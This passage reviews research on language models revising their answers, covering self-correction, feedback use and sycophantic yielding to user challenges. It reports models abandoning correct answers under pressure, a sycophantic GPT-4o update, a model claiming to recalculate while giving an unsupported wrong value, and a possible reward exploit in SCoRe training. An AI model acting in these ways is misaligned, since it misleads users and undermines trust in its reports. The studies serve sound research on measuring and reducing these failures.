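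The 0.5% limit isn't a general rule, because a model that changes more of its right answers to wrong ones can still gain accuracy if it corrects enough errors. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, on school maths problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones but corrected 48% of its errors, raising its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points.

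Zhang's study is the broadest of these, with 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also tested five different revision prompts on 11 models, using the passage questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. This supports Liu and colleagues' advice about wording, but not their claim that neutral wording makes revision helpful.

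One of Zhang's largest gains is probably misleading. Llama 3.1 8B's score on school maths rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, with 381 wrong answers corrected and 44 right ones made wrong. But this model normally scores far above 17.4% on such problems. Zhang marks an answer wrong if software can't extract it from the reply, and warns that extraction can alter the results. Many of the 381 corrections may only have put the answer in a format the software could read.

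Another option is to decide for each question whether to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to make this decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% when the classifier decided. But on the cause-and-effect questions, revising everything raised a Qwen3 coding model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, whereas its classifier blocked every useful revision and left accuracy unchanged. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that the test questions were always separate from the training questions.

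### Stronger models and harder errors

The formula gives one reason why strong models benefit less from revision. Their remaining errors may also be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, which tests detection, location and correction separately, found that the two weaker models repaired more of their errors:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors detected | Errors repaired | Largest b that avoids a loss |
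|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 57% | 17% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10% | 29% | 12.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 82% | 27% | 13.6% |

The last column follows from the formula. The experiment tested only wrong answers, so it gives no figure for b and can't show whether revision would have helped any of the models overall. It also can't show how often GPT-3.5 would call a correct answer wrong. The model's detection rate of 82% may therefore be less good than it looks, since a model that called every answer wrong would detect 100% of its errors.

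In this test, Claude recognised only 10% of its errors as errors but repaired 29%, presumably because it sometimes reached a different answer when it worked through the problem again. The paper's statement that hints about an error's location hurt all three models contradicts its detailed results, in which DeepSeek repaired eight of its 30 errors with hints and five without.

The paper's explanation is that strong models make "deeper" errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misunderstanding the problem or reasoning badly. This is plausible, since a model that misreads a question once may well misread it again. But the evidence is weak because each model classified its own errors, and DeepSeek had only 30.

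### Revision by models and by people

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared models with people who revised their answers under the same conditions. On multiple-choice maths questions, revision changed the five models' accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points, while people's accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. In a task that involved guessing the rating out of ten that went with a film review, all five models got worse after revising, while people's average squared error fell by 18%.

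On the film ratings, people's first guesses were worse than every model's, so they had more room to improve. Their revised guesses were only about as good as the models' first ones. But on maths, people started level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 83%, and gained five points after revising, while Claude lost more than one.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own reply, because the reply contains no new information. The argument doesn't hold for all revision. Someone who checks a long multiplication gets no new information about the numbers, but can still find a mistake by doing more work. There is much less to work out when rereading a film review, which may be why revision did so badly there.

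### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Revision is most promising when a model can check an answer more reliably than it can find one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this with logical formulas. The model has to assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that the whole formula is true. The number of possible combinations may be huge, but checking one only requires substituting its values and working through the formula.

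| Model | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and never made correct answers wrong on more than 2.1% of the problems. Stav and colleagues also had two models rate the subtasks of a broad reasoning benchmark. Revision helped more on subtasks whose answers were easier to check (correlation 0.65). It did little or nothing for tasks such as recommending a film, which require little reasoning and have no clear way to check the answer.

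The results on Humanity's Last Exam show that a model's score can rise after revision even if it isn't checking its answers. On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 2.5 of its original 11 percentage points and lost the other 8.5 by changing right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had so few right answers to lose. If each question had five options, replacing every answer with a random guess would have scored about 20%. Abstaining would be the sensible response to questions like these, but the test gave no credit for it.

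A model may check an answer badly even when the answer is easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can verify a solution in seconds. Yet Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 84.7% to 52.0% with Self-Refine, and o3-mini's fell from 86.7% to zero with a method that turns the task into a checklist. A fall to zero suggests that the revised replies broke some requirement of the test, such as the format, and the same problem may have affected DeepSeek-R1. Wan and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to make these two perform well.

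Competition maths is harder to check because the answer is a single whole number, and testing it usually means solving the problem again. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, models attempted 86 such problems eight times each and chose among their own answers. GPT-5.4 mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one on only 41.9%, so on about one problem in eight it chose a wrong answer despite having produced a right one.

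### Training a model to revise

Developers can train a model to revise its own answers, but the obvious methods tend not to work. A model fine-tuned on recorded corrections learns to fix the errors in those recordings, which may differ from its own. If developers use reinforcement learning and reward only the final answer, the model can earn the full reward by solving the problem the first time and repeating its answer. It may then stop revising, a failure known as behaviour collapse.

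Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called SCoRe to prevent this. It has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for the second attempt only, with a penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. It therefore continues to make its usual errors and has to learn to repair them.
2. The model earns rewards for both attempts, plus a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and an equal penalty for the reverse. Repeating the first answer earns no bonus.

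Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers to a set of maths problems. Afterwards it gained 4.4. In terms of the formula:

| | Accuracy before revision | Errors repaired (c) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 10% | 30% | 41.4% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 15% | 2% | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers unchanged, and the model became only somewhat better at fixing errors. It could have exploited the bonus by deliberately getting the first attempt wrong, but its first attempts became more accurate, so it evidently didn't do this much.

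In a fine-tuning experiment, Tsui showed that training on whole examples of correction can also help a model correct errors it can already recognise. Tsui found a direction in models' internal activity that is related to whose turn it is in the conversation and controls whether they correct an error. Adding "Wait" works almost independently of that direction, so a model seems to have more than one way to correct itself.

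### Backtracking within one answer

Reasoning models can revise their work without a second prompt. They often write "Wait" partway through a solution, then go back and try something else before giving an answer. Training that rewards only the final answer can encourage this, because a model that catches a mistake along the way earns the reward more often.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured how well "Wait" signals an error. The researchers gave partial solutions, some with a planted mistake, to a base model and to versions of it at later stages of reinforcement learning, and recorded whether each model wrote "Wait" next.

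| | "Wait" after a planted error | "Wait" after a sound passage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The base model already wrote "Wait" more often after an error, so reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency from earlier training. The trained model catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If one passage in ten contained an error, only about 24% of the trained model's "Waits" would follow an error, compared with 21% for the base model.

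A false alarm wastes tokens, but it doesn't reduce accuracy unless the model then abandons a correct step. The text after "Wait" therefore matters more than the word itself. In a blind audit of 60 sentences, experts judged that the share containing a real revision rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% after training, so about five in six still revised nothing. The audit is small, and such counts are easy to get wrong. A language model that judged the same sentences reported a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it mistakenly counted many of the base model's sentences as revisions.

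Most checks of a finished answer only restate it. None of these measurements gives c and b for backtracking in a leading model. Measuring them would require recording the answer a model was heading for before each "Wait" and comparing it with its final answer.

Backtracking may also explain why a separate round of revision adds little for some strong models. Revision raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the open-ended part of Stav and colleagues' reasoning benchmark only from 80.9% to 82.3%. They suggest the model may already have corrected itself while reasoning.

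## Revising an answer after outside feedback or a challenge

A user's objection or a program's error message gives a model new evidence, which it lacks when it revises an answer on its own. The model's confidence should change in proportion to the strength of that evidence.

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Then

P(right | objection) = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 67%

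The model should lower its confidence but keep its answer, because no alternative can be more than 33% likely. The objection is weak evidence of an error because users also object to many right answers. If they objected to only 2% of right answers, the model's confidence should fall to about 12%. If a user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the question carries no information and confidence should stay at 80%.

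An objection can also be a reason to abstain. With an error penalty of 3, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 75%. If an objection lowers its confidence from 80% to 67%, it should withdraw its answer without replacing it. Most experiments on challenges don't offer that choice and record only whether a model keeps its answer or switches.

### Tools that supply the error signal

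*CRITIC* (2023) is an early example of revision with outside help. The model drafts an answer, checks it with an external tool, and revises it based on the result. It repeats this until the check passes or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. Examples in the prompt show the model how to use the tools, so it needs no extra training.

The main problem with intrinsic self-correction is that models change right answers to wrong ones while looking for errors. A tool that never rejects a right answer solves this problem because it gives the model no reason to change one. A program passes or fails its tests, and an error message often gives the line where it failed. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and a proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what the user intended.

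Search is less dependable because the results may not settle the question. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave small open models one retrieved sentence for each trivia question they had got wrong twice. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors. Sentences that didn't contain it corrected at most 12% by the main measure, and sentences of this kind spoiled up to 70% of right answers. A passage that is on topic but lacks the answer can therefore do more harm than good.

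### Failing to use correct feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use feedback that is nearly always right. A model attempted a problem. If its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times. The researchers tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine tasks.

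Detailed feedback helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73% of 30 problems from a 2024 maths competition with it, compared with 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the valid feedback. On the competition problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points short.

The researchers had another model classify the problems that Claude never solved by cause of failure. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faults in the feedback. Some of these failures may reflect inability rather than the stubbornness the term suggests. No model got more than 20% right on an unfamiliar kind of multiplication, and a model that can't carry out a correction will fail even if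 it accepts it.

The multiple-choice results are better evidence of resistance to feedback. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so a program that never repeated a rejected option would get everything right by its fourth attempt. Maverick reached about 86% when told only that its answer was wrong. On other multiple-choice tests, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. High initial confidence didn't explain the failures, at least on multiplication.

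In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write short texts that met exact requirements, such as a word count with certain phrases included. To rule out poor feedback, they used software to list every remaining violation after each draft, including how many words to add or delete. The models could revise each text up to eight times, and there were 480 cases of each type.

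| Model | Exact length | Required words in set places | Sentence count with other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The best models almost solve this task, so failure to act on exact feedback isn't a general limit of language models. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since Llama 3.1 8B beat the much larger Qwen3 32B on exact length. Better first drafts don't explain them either, because when Llama and three other small models revised identical drafts, Llama's success rate was 43 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'.

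Depending on the requirement, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly. The researchers deleted the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversations of two models that were repeating themselves. Both became over 40 percentage points more likely to write something new on the next try, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

These requirements are unusually easy to act on because the feedback is effectively an instruction, such as "delete 12 words". A failed test or a comment on a proof may show that something is wrong without showing the model how to fix it.

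### "Are you sure?"

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) describe FlipFlop, an early experiment on how models respond to challenges that offer no new evidence. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then questioned each answer. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But because 88% of its answers were right to begin with, it lost about nine right answers per 100 questions and corrected about three wrong ones, or roughly 24% of its errors.

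The wording of the challenge mattered a lot. Accuracy fell by an average of 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" In *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), simple objections led models to correct the most wrong answers, and objections that cited sources led them to abandon the most right ones. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits that benchmark and points out that such tests each fix the wording, the number of turns and whether the user names an answer, as if these choices didn't affect the result.

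Tran tested the effect of objecting to an answer separately from the effect of supplying the correct one. When told "I think that's wrong", small models abandoned right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. For 81 errors that Qwen 2.5 7B had already repeated once, asking again several times fixed two, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%. When offered the option to abstain, the model corrected none of these errors, but it abstained on 94% of them and on 62% of the questions it had kept getting right. It could therefore tell to some extent which answers were doubtful, but it withdrew far too many correct ones.

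Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 much stronger models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replayed the same conversation with and without the user's challenge, to subtract the changes that happen when a model simply answers again. Their main questions asked for moral judgements, and they didn't mark the answers as right or wrong.

A model that yields to one kind of challenge may resist another. When the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its judgement rose by 38 points, but a mild challenge without an opinion raised it by only 5. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 13 and 22. Models also yielded much more on questions where their answers varied between attempts, roughly as the Bayesian rule requires, though Claude Opus 5 hardly yielded on any of them.

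The researchers also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model was correcting an error or just giving in to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points when the user stated the opposite answer and by 65 points after a mild challenge. Most of the challenges led it to redo the calculation. It showed its work in 15% of replies without a challenge and 70% to 91% with one, and most replies that showed work ended with the right answer. A challenge that carries no information can therefore still be useful if it prompts the model to do work it had skipped.

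By contrast, Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones in response to the same stated opinion, usually without showing any calculation. Both models ran without extended reasoning, so Haiku might do better in products that have it switched on.

### Why models yield

The usual explanation for why models agree with mistaken users is that they are trained on people's approval. Someone who believes a false claim may rate a reply that agrees with them higher than one that corrects them. If developers reward the model for high ratings, they make agreement more likely. Such ratings can also favour a confident guess over an honest abstention.

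In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please, so it began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

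That episode is good evidence that approval can make yielding worse, but not that yielding starts there. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. They measured how often the models abandoned right answers to maths and medical questions when a user objected with increasing force:

| Model | After pretraining | After example replies | After preference training | Final version |
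|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models yielded most before any post-training, and preference training reduced yielding in two of them. The figures from before post-training are less reliable, because models at that stage often ignore the question and invent a new one. The researchers had to filter out such replies. Post-training did make the models more likely to agree with a user's opinions on subjects such as politics, but much of that increase came before preference training.

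Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt, whoever makes them. They gave four leading models questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They followed it about as often when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would. If models were yielding only to win the user's approval, they should have yielded less when the user couldn't see the reply.

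In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how far models depart from the Bayesian standard. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then got advice from an imaginary second model with a stated accuracy. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice had nearly the right effect. Gemma usually switched to the answer of an adviser with 50% accuracy if it had been less than about 77% sure of its own, even though such advice provides no information on a two-way question.

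Showing Gemma its first answer reduced how often it changed that answer after opposing advice, from 85% of the time to 39%. The two biases partly cancel, so a model can seem reasonably balanced while giving too much weight both to criticism and to its own earlier answers.

### Defending an error against good evidence

A model that resists false objections may also resist true ones. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted answers suggested by a user and by a source described as trustworthy. Half the suggestions were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the users' suggestions and 98% of the sources', while Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% and 27%. Claude Opus 5 looks much better on a measure that counts only yielding to users, but it hardly distinguishes a user's unsupported opinion from a textbook. System prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them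 less willing to follow reliable sources.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found the same trade-off in training. They measured how often small open models abandoned a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one, and how often the models repaired a wrong answer when given a relevant reference note. These are averages over four datasets:

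| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Repaired when the user presents the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

A model can resist pressure and still respond to evidence, as Qwen3 8B did. But when the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its answers under pressure on fact-checking questions, the rate at which it abandoned right answers fell by 33 points, and the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell by 54. Training on both goals together worked better, though it didn't remove the trade-off in every case. Sinha (2026) likewise finds in *SycoBench-600* that a model's willingness to change its answer doesn't show that it can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

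Being able to check an answer seems to help a model more than being told to stand firm. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested six ways of making models resist false claims from scripted peers, and all six also made models less receptive to correct claims. Models resisted the group best when they could check the answer independently.

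Written reasoning can also make a model less likely to correct an error. Huang and Zhang put a derivation with one false step into Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply. When a user disputed the result, the model was 29 to 41 points less likely to abandon it than when the reply contained only the wrong value and conclusion.

### How much a retraction is worth

A user can treat a model's retraction as evidence in the same way that the model should treat an objection:

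odds that the answer was wrong, after a retraction = odds before × (share of wrong answers retracted ÷ share of right answers retracted)

For GPT-4 in the FlipFlop experiment, the ratio was about 3, so a retraction raised the chance that the original answer was wrong from 12% to about 28%. This gave the user good reason to check the answer, but most of the answers GPT-4 retracted were right. A refusal to retract was even less informative, lowering the chance of an error only from 12% to about 9%.

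The ratio varies between models and kinds of question. On the arithmetic problems, a retraction by Sonnet 4.6 was strong evidence of an error, while a retraction by Haiku 4.5 in response to a stated opinion was slight evidence that its first answer had been right. If a model seldom changes its answer whatever the evidence, its refusal to retract is weak evidence that the answer is right. Agreement with an answer the user suggested is also weak evidence, since a model such as Sonnet 5 accepts most suggestions.

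Users rarely know these rates, but they can look at what the model did before it changed its answer. In one of Huang and Zhang's conversations, Haiku 4.5 had worked through 54 rounds of a calculation and reached the correct conclusion. When the user disagreed, the model wrote that it was recalculating, but gave a new, wrong value without showing any calculation. The user could see that the calculation was missing without knowing the right answer.
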